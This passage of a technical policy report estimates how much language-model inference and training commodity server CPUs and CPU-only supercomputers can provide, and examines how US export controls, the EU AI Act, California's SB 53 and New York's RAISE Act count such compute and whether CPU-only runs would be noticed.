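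Serving a single user costs far more per token. At low loads, the 6972P generated nearly 30 tokens a second per user. If two of these chips together drew their full rated 1,000 watts to serve one person, a million tokens would take more than 9 kilowatt-hours and cost over 90 cents (own arithmetic). The true cost would be lower, because chips waiting for memory may draw less than their rated power, and the server would use some of that electricity even when idle.

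An H100 is much more efficient. At 3,040 tokens a second and a rated 700 watts, it produces nearly 16 million tokens per kilowatt-hour with Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times as large (own calculation, counting only the chip's power). Electricity use is not a great obstacle for someone who already owns idle Xeons, but it is a good reason not to buy them for this purpose.

### An estimate of usable capacity

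If Lenovo's MLPerf result scales with peak TOPS, an AMX Xeon with the average peak of 205 TOPS would generate about 141 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B. For the bandwidth comparison, we assume each chip has 300 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. This is close to the 307 gigabytes a second available in the servers that Chrapek and colleagues used, which have eight memory channels running at 4,800 million transfers a second.

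The table gives the result for about 24.3 million chips (own arithmetic). The ranges treat the errors in the fleet size and the three discounts as independent.

| Measure | Whole fleet | Usable, central | Usable, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents by peak TOPS | 2.5 million | 0.52 million | 0.17 to 1.1 million |
| H100 equivalents by bandwidth | 2.2 million | 0.46 million | 0.15 to 0.9 million |
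| H100 equivalents by benchmark speed | 0.7 million | 0.15 million | 0.05 to 0.3 million |
| Tokens written a day, Llama 3.1 8B | 300 trillion | 60 trillion | 20 to 130 trillion |

Bandwidth and TOPS give similar totals for the fleet, although they differ a lot for the 6980P. The average Xeon has fewer cores sharing its memory channels than the 6980P, so it has more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic.

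The benchmark row is the most realistic for running a small model in bulk. Nvidia reports 18,370 tokens a second per GPU on the same MLPerf test, using chips newer than the H100 and a 4-bit number format. About 39,000 of those GPUs could match the central estimate of 60 trillion tokens a day. The conversion to H100s is approximate because it uses Nvidia's ratio of 3.7 between the B200 and the H100, which comes from a different model.

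The number of tokens generated depends heavily on the task. Each output token in the MLPerf test came with almost seven tokens of prompt, and shorter prompts would leave more time for generating output. Lenovo's power figures imply about 780 tokens a second from two 32-core chips at their rated power, nearly three times the rate per chip assumed here. Response-time limits reduce throughput, and if the whole fleet slowed as much as Lenovo's server did under MLPerf's limits, the central estimate would drop to about 22 trillion tokens a day.

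Most of this capacity suits small models. The documentation of SGLang, the software used in the LMSYS tests, recommends ordinary AMX Xeons for dense models of up to about 10 billion parameters, or for mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 10 billion active parameters. It says dense models above 20 billion parameters should run on two flagship Xeon 6 chips. In measurements by Chrapek and colleagues, a 32-core Xeon ran Llama 2 7B at under 200 milliseconds a token, which is faster than people read, but Llama 2 70B took longer than that even on two processors.

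A small part of the fleet can run the largest open models, for which CPUs have an advantage over accelerators in memory capacity. LMSYS says that DeepSeek-R1 normally needs 8 or even 16 high-end accelerators, mainly because of its size. One server with two 6980Ps can hold the whole model, though it generates only about 15 tokens a second for a single user.

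## Judging whether a large language model can be trained on CPUs alone

CPUs can train a language model without accelerators. A Japanese team trained one on the Fugaku supercomputer and released it in May 2024. That same month, *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a paper on the economics of such models, stated that there was "no doubt" that only GPUs and similar chips could train them. It is still uncertain how large a model CPUs can train, and at what cost. The Fugaku model was small, but Fugaku's processors have no matrix engines, and recent server CPUs are many times faster by their specifications.

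### The test

A rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic needed to train a Transformer:

Training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights, and reading a token takes 2 operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to find how to reduce the error. This takes about 4 more operations per weight, because the software has to calculate the effects of both the weights and each layer's inputs. The total of about 6 operations per weight for each token leaves out the arithmetic in attention that compares tokens with each other, which is small unless the texts are very long. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

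The training time is then:

Days = training operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation accounts for everything that keeps a chip below its peak, such as waiting for memory or for other chips. Over a whole run, it also accounts for time lost to hardware failures. The operation counts, utilisation figures and chip conversions below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

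We can check the rule against Meta's LLaMA 65B. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that training the model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 2,048 Nvidia A100s about 21 days. The rule gives 5.5 × 10²³ operations for that run. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chips would have run at about 47% of their peak, which is plausible for a well-tuned run.

Some accelerator runs are less efficient. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 H100-hours for a French model with 7 billion parameters and about 2.3 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens takes only about 5% of the computation the chips could have done in those hours. The total may include tests and restarts, so the software probably ran faster than this suggests, but someone planning a training run has to pay for tests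 and restarts too.

The peak in the formula must be for a number format that suits training, normally a 16-bit one. The Xeon 6980P's peak in BF16 is 419 trillion operations a second at all-core turbo, half its INT8 figure. Training, like prefill, keeps a matrix engine much busier than decode does.

Training also needs enough memory, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter, to store the weights, the gradients used to update them and the running averages that guide those updates. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs about 208 gigabytes, plus space for intermediate results. A CPU server with 1,536 gigabytes, like the one in Intel's DeepSeek tests, could hold this data for about 96 billion parameters, excluding intermediate results.

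### Fugaku-LLM

Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each with one A64FX, a 48-core Arm processor from Fujitsu. Each core has two 512-bit vector units, which together perform up to 128 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, an eighth of an AMX core's rate in BF16. The whole machine peaks at 2.1 exaFLOPS (2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). That is about 13 trillion operations a second per node.

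Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes training a model with 13 billion parameters on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 Fugaku nodes. This takes about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a twentieth of the LLaMA 65B run. The nodes' combined 16-bit peak throughput equaled that of about 184 H100s or 435 Xeon 6980Ps.

The machine needed a lot of software work to reach a useful speed. The researchers first ported Megatron-DeepSpeed, a framework for training large models on many GPUs. They then rewrote parts of the matrix multiplication library, which made matrix multiplication six times as fast.

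Communication was the other bottleneck. A Fugaku node has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so at least seven nodes have to share one copy of the model. The team combined three ways of dividing the work. Tokyo Tech names only one, pipeline parallelism, which gives successive layers to different processors. The other two are usually tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix among several processors, and data parallelism, which gives each group of processors its own copy of the model and different training text. The groups must regularly average their adjustments to the weights, and all of them wait if this exchange is slow. The team also made communication three times as fast by improving the library that handles such exchanges on Fugaku's network.

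Multiplying these gains together does not give the overall speedup. If matrix multiplication and communication accounted for the whole running time and did not overlap, training became between three and six times as fast. The baseline was software written for other hardware, so the gains don't measure how close the final version came to the chip's peak performance.

Tokyo Tech gives neither the training time nor the utilisation. The run would have taken 45 hours at peak speed, or about 19 days at 10% of peak. Tokyo Tech (2023) announced the start of the project in May 2023, a year before the release, so utilisation must have been at least 0.5%, though this is a very loose bound. The A64FX's number formats may also have slowed training. Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu uses Fugaku supercomputer to train LLM* lists FP64, FP32, FP16 and INT8, but not BF16. FP16 covers a much narrower range of values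 than BF16, which makes training less stable, and switching to FP32 would halve the peak speed.

Fugaku-LLM was trained entirely on CPUs, and people could download and use the finished model. It averaged 5.5 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, and scored 9.18 on the humanities and social science tasks. Tokyo Tech calls the average the highest among open models trained on original data produced in Japan. That group excludes models made by further training foreign open models on Japanese text, which was the approach most Japanese developers were taking at the time.

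The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) pointed out that the team had used only 8.7% of Fugaku and suggested that the whole machine could train a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. Both figures are 11.5 times those of the team's run. Because the number of operations grows with the product of parameters and tokens, the larger run would need about 132 times as many operations on 11.5 times as many nodes. It would therefore take 11.5 times as long, even if the extra nodes caused no delay. In the original training time, the full machine could at best train a model with about 44 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens, if both were scaled equally.

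### BaGuaLu and the new Sunway machine

*BaGuaLu* (2022) describes a much larger Chinese effort, which developed software for training models on an entire exascale supercomputer, the new generation of the Sunway line, using more than 37 million processor cores. The software ran mixture-of-experts models with trillions of parameters at about 1 exaFLOPS.

A Sunway core is much simpler than a Xeon core. The SW26010-Pro processor has 390 cores in six groups, each with one management core and 64 compute cores. A compute core has a vector unit and a small local memory that software must fill, whereas a Xeon's hardware fills its caches automatically. The chip has no matrix engine. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* gives its 16-bit peak as 55.3 trillion operations a second, about four times that of an A64FX.

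Inside each node, BaGuaLu uses hardware-specific code to keep the compute cores supplied with data from their local memories. Across nodes, it places different experts on different processors and sends each token to the processors that hold the experts it needs. It keeps many copies of other parts of the model, which process different text in parallel. Sending tokens between processors puts a heavy load on Sunway's network. Each set of 256 nodes has only 48 links to the rest of the machine, so when many nodes send data at once, traffic between sets is much slower than traffic within a set.

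At 390 cores per chip, 37 million cores make up about 95,000 chips, with a combined peak of 5.3 exaFLOPS. BaGuaLu therefore ran at about 19% of peak, which is respectable for such a large machine.

BaGuaLu demonstrated speed, which is different from training a model to completion. A few training steps are enough to measure operations per second, but finishing a model takes many more, sometimes hundreds of thousands, along with good data and a machine that can recover from failures for weeks. The usual evidence of a finished model is a token count, test scores or released weights, and Fugaku-LLM has all three.

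The parameter count can also be misleading, because only the parameters active for each token add to the training arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model with trillions of parameters may therefore take less arithmetic to train than a much smaller dense model. The speed is more informative. At 1 exaFLOPS, the Sunway machine would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 116 days if it could run that long.

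There is little sign that language-model work on Sunway continued at this scale. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which shares its name with the earlier Sunway project, is about training mixture-of-experts models on more than 10,000 GPUs.

### LineShine, a CPU-only machine with matrix engines

Neither Fugaku nor the Sunway machine shows how well a matrix engine performs in large-scale training. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that entered the TOP500 ranking at number one in June 2026, is better evidence. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) confirms that the machine uses only CPUs and sustained 2.198 exaFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic.

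*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the system's LX2 processor as an Arm chip with 304 cores, each with vector and matrix (SME) units. The chip peaks at 241 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory on the package, which delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second. The report also gives 64 gigabytes per chip in one place, but *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation run on the machine, confirms that this is the figure for a two-processor node. Press reports attribute the chip to Huawei, but Dongarra writes that the manufacturer is not stated.

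Dongarra puts the whole machine's 16-bit peak at about 11 exaFLOPS, equal to that of about 11,000 H100s. The table compares the processors.

| Processor | Matrix engine | 16-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Chips equal to one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX (Fugaku) | None | 13 | 75 |
| SW26010-Pro (Sunway) | None | 55 | 18 |
| LX2 (LineShine) | SME | 241 | 4.1 |
| Xeon 6980P | AMX | 419 | 2.4 |

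LineShine has already trained AI models. Cnews.cz's *Navzdory sankcím*, a Czech report from before the TOP500 ranking, says the machine sustained 1.54 exaFLOPS in BF16 while training a model with 6.3 billion parameters, with a peak of 2.16. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* also gives the 1.54 figure, and both list 40,960 processors. Their core count of about 2.45 million is wrong, since 40,960 chips with 304 cores each have 12.45 million. If all the chips took part, the sustained speed was 16% of their combined peak.

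Cnews.cz calls it only an AI model, so it may not have been a language model. Much of LineShine's AI work is scientific. For example, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training models that predict the forces between atoms. That team used PyTorch, with 16 processes per node and 38 cores per process, so the machine can run familiar AI software. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists large-model inference among the machine's uses, but not training language models.

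Language model training might run faster or slower than 1.54 exaFLOPS. Transformers use many of the large matrix multiplications that suit SME, and Dongarra reports that tuned routines for operations such as attention use more than 40% of the SME units' capacity. But a larger model must be split among more chips, which adds communication. At 1.54 exaFLOPS, LineShine would repeat the Fugaku-LLM training run in under six hours and train LLaMA 65B in about four days.

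LineShine is slower than the largest GPU machines, but it is easily fast enough for serious training if real models can use even a fifth of the 7.92 exaFLOPS it reached on HPL-MxP. This benchmark solves a huge system of equations mostly in low precision, and LineShine's score is about 72% of its 16-bit peak. The score is less than half that of the American machine El Capitan, and Tom's Hardware concludes that this limits LineShine's usefulness for training and inference. TOP500 notes that the score is only 3.6 times LineShine's 64-bit result and takes this as a sign of a CPU-only design without dedicated low-precision accelerators. But LineShine does have matrix engines, which speed up 64-bit arithmetic too. Its 16-bit peak is therefore only four times its 64-bit peak, so 3.6 is close to the most it could gain.

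There is less evidence for AMX. Large machines use Xeons with AMX to support GPUs. The Lucie team trained its model on H100 GPUs in nodes that also contained Sapphire Rapids Xeons. On Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel GPUs, engineers enabled AMX for the HPL-MxP benchmark. The score rose from 10.6 to 11.64 exaFLOPS, and *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) identifies AMX as the most clearly identifiable change between the two runs. Nobody seems to have published a full training run of a large language model on AMX or SME processors alone.

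### A worked example with 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days on Xeon 6980Ps. Some laws use this number of operations as a threshold. It is about 340 times the number used to train Fugaku-LLM, and would be enough to train a dense model with 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens.

In 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 30% utilisation, one 6980P performs 419 trillion × 0.30 × 7.776 million operations, or about 9.8 × 10²⁰. Performing 10²⁵ operations in that time would therefore take about 10,200 processors. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for H100s at an assumed 40% utilisation. The power figures include only the processors, at their rated 500 watts for the Xeon and 700 watts for the H100.

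| Processor and utilisation | Processors | Power (MW) | Energy over 90 days (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P, 30% | 10,200 | 5.1 | 11 |
| Xeon 6980P, 20% | 15,300 | 7.7 | 17 |
| Xeon 6980P, 15% | 20,400 | 10.2 | 22 |
| Xeon 6980P, 10% | 30,700 | 15.3 | 33 |
| H100, 40% | 3,250 | 2.3 | 5 |

### Which utilisation is realistic

The choice between 10% and 30% changes the number of chips by a factor of three, so it matters more than any other assumption here. No large AMX training run exists to settle that choice, but several results are relevant.

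| Case | Type of work | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B on A100s | Training run | 47% |
| BaGuaLu on Sunway | Speed demonstration | 19% |
| 6.3-billion-parameter model on LineShine | Training speed | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on two Xeon 6787Ps | Inference, if in BF16 | 17% |
| Lucie 7B on H100s | Whole training campaign | 5% |

A capable team could realistically expect, it seems, 10 to 20% of peak, with 15% as a central guess. Both CPU supercomputers stayed below 20%, even with custom networks and software tuned by specialists. The Xeon result comes from a single server, which avoids having to coordinate thousands of machines. *DualPace* cites 40 trillion operations a second for a Granite Rapids chip, which would be about a tenth of the 6980P's peak, though that test may have used a smaller model of the chip.

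A matrix engine makes training faster but also tends to lower utilisation. Suppose a CPU with only vector units spends 80% of its time multiplying matrices and 20% on everything else. If a matrix engine makes the multiplication eight times as fast, it takes 10% of the original time, while the rest still takes 20%. The whole program runs 3.3 times as fast on a chip with eight times the peak throughput, so utilisation falls by more than half. Fugaku and Sunway results therefore probably do not carry over directly to AMX machines.

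The clock speed is another reason to doubt the 30% figure. The example calculates utilisation from peak performance at 3.2 gigahertz, which the 6980P may not sustain with all its matrix engines running. At 2.0 gigahertz, the same throughput would require 48% utilisation, slightly more than the A100s achieved with LLaMA 65B.

Better software could raise the range, as it did on Fugaku. Developers of training software have given AMX far less attention than Nvidia's GPUs, so there is probably room for improvement. Reaching 30% is possible, but it would be about twice the LineShine result, so it is a poor figure to use for budgeting.

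### The network

The 10²⁵ example also needs a fast network. Suppose that 64 processors share each copy of the 290-billion-parameter model, that they run at 15% utilisation, and that the cluster processes 16 million tokens between updates. Each update takes about 22 seconds of computing. Every processor must then send about 18 gigabytes to average its adjustments with those of the other copies. This exchange takes over 14 seconds at 10 gigabits a second per processor, but only about a fifth of a second at the 800 gigabits a second that LineShine's network provides.

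Software can hide some of this delay by sending data while the processors are still calculating. But the 64 processors that share a copy of the model also have to exchange results during every layer, and those exchanges are harder to overlap with calculation. A hall of servers built for websites would need new network equipment before it could train such a model efficiently, and training across separate sites is even harder.

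### Cost and power compared with accelerators

Counting only chip prices, the Xeon 6980P may offer nearly the same peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 accelerator. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compares the B300 with top CPUs from 2025, including the Xeon 6978P, a close relative of the 6980P. The B300 costs almost five times as much as these CPUs and uses 2.2 to 3.1 times the power. Assuming a dense 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second, the B300 is also about 5.4 times as fast as a 6980P.

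With the B300 at 40% utilisation and the Xeon at 15%, the CPU buyer pays nearly three times as much for chips to do the same training. The buyer also needs about 14 times as many processors, and the extra boards, memory and network links could easily cost more than the difference in chip prices.

CPUs use more electricity than GPUs for the same training run. In the 10²⁵ example, Xeons at 15% utilisation use about 4.5 times as much as the H100s, and the gap with a B300 is wider. The extra 17 gigawatt-hours compared with the H100s cost about $1.7 million at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the price of 20,000 server processors.

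How close CPUs come to accelerators in energy efficiency depends on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, the CPU-only LineShine performs 52 billion operations a second per watt, according to TOP500, not far below the 61 billion of El Capitan, which uses accelerators. CPU-only machines have improved a great deal since Fugaku, which performs 15 to 17 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. But on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision benchmark, El Capitan is about three times as efficient as LineShine, assuming that each machine draws the same power as in the 64-bit benchmark. Accelerators gain much more than CPUs from the shorter number formats that matter for AI.

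These comparisons assume that someone is buying chips to train a model. The Fugaku team already had its machine, and Tokyo Tech cites the global GPU shortage as a reason for using it. LineShine's owners are in a similar position, since US controls restrict China's access to accelerators. At the 1.54 exaFLOPS it has reached in training, LineShine would take about 75 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If its nodes drew as much power as they do in the TOP500 benchmark, the run would use about 70 gigawatt-hours. That is roughly eight times what an H100 cluster would use for the same run, based on the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $7 million. Scientists' loss of 90% of the machine's nodes for two and a half months would probably be a greater sacrifice.

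## Applying rules that count compute by data centre or by training run

The EU counts the operations in a training run, whatever the hardware, so a company that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a language model on Xeons would have to notify the European Commission if it meant to offer the model in the EU. The main US rule on data centre compute adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips in a data centre. It probably includes only chips that US AI chip controls already cover, so the same Xeons might not count at all.

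### The US limit for data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced AI chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of such chips while demand in China fell. In response, BIS added section 744.24 to the export regulations through its interim rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

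An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a covered item is going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. National Law Review points out that chips installed in a US data centre have not been exported, so the section's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents them in Virginia.

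The limit also applies after delivery, so an operator that starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies needs a licence for chips it already has. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that operators who were already serving such companies on a significant scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### Which chips enter the sum

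According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers items in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090 and the related .z entries, including 5A992.z. It does not cover Xeons classified under 5A992.c.

This determines which shipments can need a licence. But many data centres contain both covered and uncovered chips, and the operator has to know which to add up. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, aggregate TPP, defined in section 772.1, is the sum of the TPP values of "the specified ICs or commodities in the relevant group". In the export regulations, "specified" usually means listed in a particular entry, so the natural reading is that only covered chips count.

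The rule's preamble supports this, as BIS writes there that it wants to limit remote access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors" (SI, for Super Intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI). An older licence exception, which the November rule removed, worked the same way, with cumulative TPP defined as the sum for items in 3A090.a, 4A090.a and a list of .z entries.

An instruction for licence applicants provides some evidence for the wider reading. Under it, the aggregate TPP of an exported item is the sum of the TPP of "each integrated circuit", which, read literally, would include the CPUs inside a GPU server. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations, showed the instruction as current in August 2026. But the instruction is about filling in a form, and it predates the new definition.

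In practice, lawyers also seem to leave CPUs out of the count. National Law Review gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,592,000 for an Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, which is exactly the total for its 72 GPUs without its 36 CPUs.

Uncovered chips therefore most likely don't count toward the total. Including them could matter for a data centre near the limit. With eight H100s and two Xeon 6980Ps per server, a data centre exceeds 12 million TPP at 95 servers if only the GPUs count, but at 86 if the Xeons also count at all-core turbo (own arithmetic). BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies how to add up compute as a key issue to raise.

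### Twelve million TPP in Xeons

The table shows how many processors it takes to exceed the limit. The H100 figures come from the National Law Review, and the rest are our own calculations.

| Processor | TPP that counts | Processors needed | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 with eight GPUs |
| Xeon 6980P, all-core turbo | 6,711 | 1,789 | 895 with two CPUs |
| Xeon 6980P, base clock, if in paragraph b | 4,194 | 2,862 | 1,431 with two CPUs |
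| Xeon 8592+, all-core turbo | 3,041 | 3,947 | 1,974 with two CPUs |
| Xeon 6980P, as Intel lists it (5A992.c) | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last row matters most. It would take 20,400 6980P chips to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 15% utilisation. If the 6980P is covered, those chips total 137 million TPP, more than 11 times the limit. If Intel's classification is right and the chip is not covered, a Chinese company could rent all of them in Malaysia and its aggregate TPP would be zero.

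Treating the 6980P as covered also leads to odd results. The 1,789 processors have about 229,000 cores, which a large Chinese retailer or games company might plausibly rent abroad for ordinary business. Section 744.24 counts the compute a customer can access, regardless of use. The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. Holland & Knight quote a definition limited to tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, so a payment system or a game server would not qualify.

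CPU cloud operators would also find it hard to calculate the total. TPP is a figure for a whole chip, but cloud companies rent out a few cores at a time. If a customer rents 8 of a 6980P's 128 cores, the operator could count one-sixteenth of the chip's TPP or all of it. Customers also add and drop servers from hour to hour, so the total may rise above the limit within a day.

Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network. Cloud companies routinely run ordinary CPU services this way, so a provider might have to count its servers in several countries together. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the compute rented by separate restricted customers must also be added together. If three Chinese companies each rented 700 Xeon 6980Ps, each would have access to about 4.7 million TPP, and the combined total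 would be about 14.1 million.

These difficulties suggest that BIS wrote the section with accelerators in mind. They don't prove that it meant to leave CPUs out.

### The 50 percent test

BIS now interprets Section 744.23, the older control on AI hardware exported "for an entity" of concern, as depending on whether a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's "total compute". This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to a data centre far below 12 million TPP.

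Here, counting CPUs could help a Chinese customer by lowering its share of the compute. Suppose a data centre has 100 H100s, all rented to a Chinese company, and 300 Xeon 6980Ps that other customers use. The company uses 100% of the compute if only the H100s count, but 44% by TPP if the Xeons count too (own arithmetic). "Total compute" is a broader phrase than "aggregate TPP", so an operator could argue for including the CPUs even if they are not covered. That would be risky without BIS's agreement, because the company would have exclusive use of every AI chip on the site.

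### Laws that count training operations

Laws that count training operations avoid the problem of classifying chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but otherwise it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

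The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the operations either from the hardware and its utilisation or from the model's architecture, usually with the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. Both methods work for CPUs.

The hardware-based method is less useful to an outsider checking a CPU run. An official who knew only that 20,400 Xeon 6980Ps had run for 90 days would have to guess the utilisation. The total would be about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations at 10% utilisation and about 2 × 10²⁵ at 30% (own arithmetic). The parameter and token counts give a much more reliable estimate, but the developer has to supply them.

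California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point operations. This makes little difference for Xeons because developers normally train in BF16, a floating-point format. Unlike TPP, neither law multiplies the number of operations by bit length.

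Anyone who develops such a model must publish a report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and the same revenue line for large developers. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

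No CPU-only training run is known to have come near any of these thresholds. Training Fugaku-LLM took about 3 × 10²² operations, below even the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 204,000 Xeon 6980Ps at 15% utilisation. LineShine would need just over two years to reach that total at the 1.54 exaFLOPS it has sustained in training.

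The US data centre limit is much stricter than these thresholds. A customer with access to exactly 12 million TPP of H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation. The same TPP of Xeons at 15% utilisation would take almost three years (own arithmetic).

### Whether anyone would notice a CPU-only run

All three training laws rely on developers to report themselves. A developer could hide a run more easily on CPUs, but whether the developer releases the model matters more than the hardware.

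If a company releases a powerful model, officials can ask how the company trained it. The AI Act requires developers to document the training operations, training time and energy use, and the Commission can demand these records. The Commission can also evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To be believable, a false figure for training compute would have to be consistent with the model's size and abilities, which do not depend on the type of chip.

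California has fewer ways to check. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not set up inspections of training hardware. Developers do not have to file a notice when a run passes 10²⁶ operations. If a developer kept the model for internal use, the state would probably learn of the run from the risk summaries that large developers send, or from an employee.

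The hardest case is a company that ignores the law and trains a model without releasing it, because someone would have to notice the computers. Governments that watch data centres tend to look for GPUs. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under that requirement, a site with only CPUs would report only its power use.

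Some training runs would be easy to detect but would not trigger any duty under these rules. LineShine is the top machine in a public ranking, but if its owners trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, they would have to notify the European Commission only if they offered the model in the EU.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

BIS has long advised that, for most cloud services, renting out computing capacity is not an export because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to this guidance. The exception covers only advanced AI hardware, so a company that rents out 5A992.c Xeons can presumably still rely on the guidance, though it must obey sanctions and other restrictions on particular customers.

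An exporter of covered hardware must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The operator must also check whom its customers serve, because a customer from an unrestricted country can trigger the rule by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one.

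These checks can apply to customers who rent only CPUs. BIS expects the exporter to learn whether "any data center customers" have owners in Macau or a D:5 country, and that wording is not limited to customers who use AI chips. A Chinese company that rents ordinary Xeons from a data centre that also buys H100s may have to reveal its owners, even though its Xeons do not count towards the total. The November rule requires no such check at a data centre that buys no covered items.

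Licences to export AI chips to China carry a similar duty. Since January 2026, BIS has required the recipient to screen remote users rigorously and keep out unauthorised ones. The recipient of a 6980P would have this duty if the chip was shipped under such a licence, but not if it was shipped as a mass-market product.

Broader checks have so far not become law. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any foreign customer's training of certain large AI models. The proposal covered rented processing power in general, so it would have included CPU servers, but BIS does not appear to have finalized it. California's SB 1047 would have required checks on customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act place their main duties on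 model developers and don't require cloud companies to identify their customers.

| Rule | Unit counted | Do CPUs count? | Who would notice a CPU-only case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 744.24 | Aggregate TPP that restricted companies can access; limit of 12 million | Only if they fall under 3A090 or a .z entry | Exporters and data centre operators, if the CPUs are covered; otherwise probably nobody |
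| US section 744.23, as BIS reads it | Restricted company's share of a data centre's total compute; limit of 50% | Uncovered CPUs cannot trigger it, but might count in the total | Exporters and data centre operators, if the CPUs are covered |
| EU AI Act | Training operations; presumption above 10²⁵ | Yes | The developer; the Commission, mainly after release |
| California SB 53 | Training operations; above 10²⁶ | Yes | The developer and its employees; the public after release |
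| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Training operations; above 10²⁶ | Yes | The developer; the state office where large developers register |
| US cloud identification proposal of 2024, not in force | Foreign customers, and their training of certain large models | Yes | The cloud company |

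## Tracking commodity processors and verifying their use

A government could start detecting CPU-only AI work by finding out where the processors are. The US Congress is close to requiring this for AI chips sold abroad, but a detailed text from June 2026 leaves CPUs out. Recent server CPUs could support some of the same checks, since they can already produce signed statements about themselves. But tracking them would take far more work per unit of computing power than tracking AI chips, and it would miss AI work on servers that never move.

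### How chip tracking works

The simplest tool is a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location. The seller makes the first entry, and the register stays accurate only if later owners report every move, resale and disposal. Because the register contains only what people declare, the authorities need a way to check it.

One way to track a chip is for a trusted server, called a landmark, to send it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The signature shows that the reply came from a device holding that key, and the random number shows that the reply is new.

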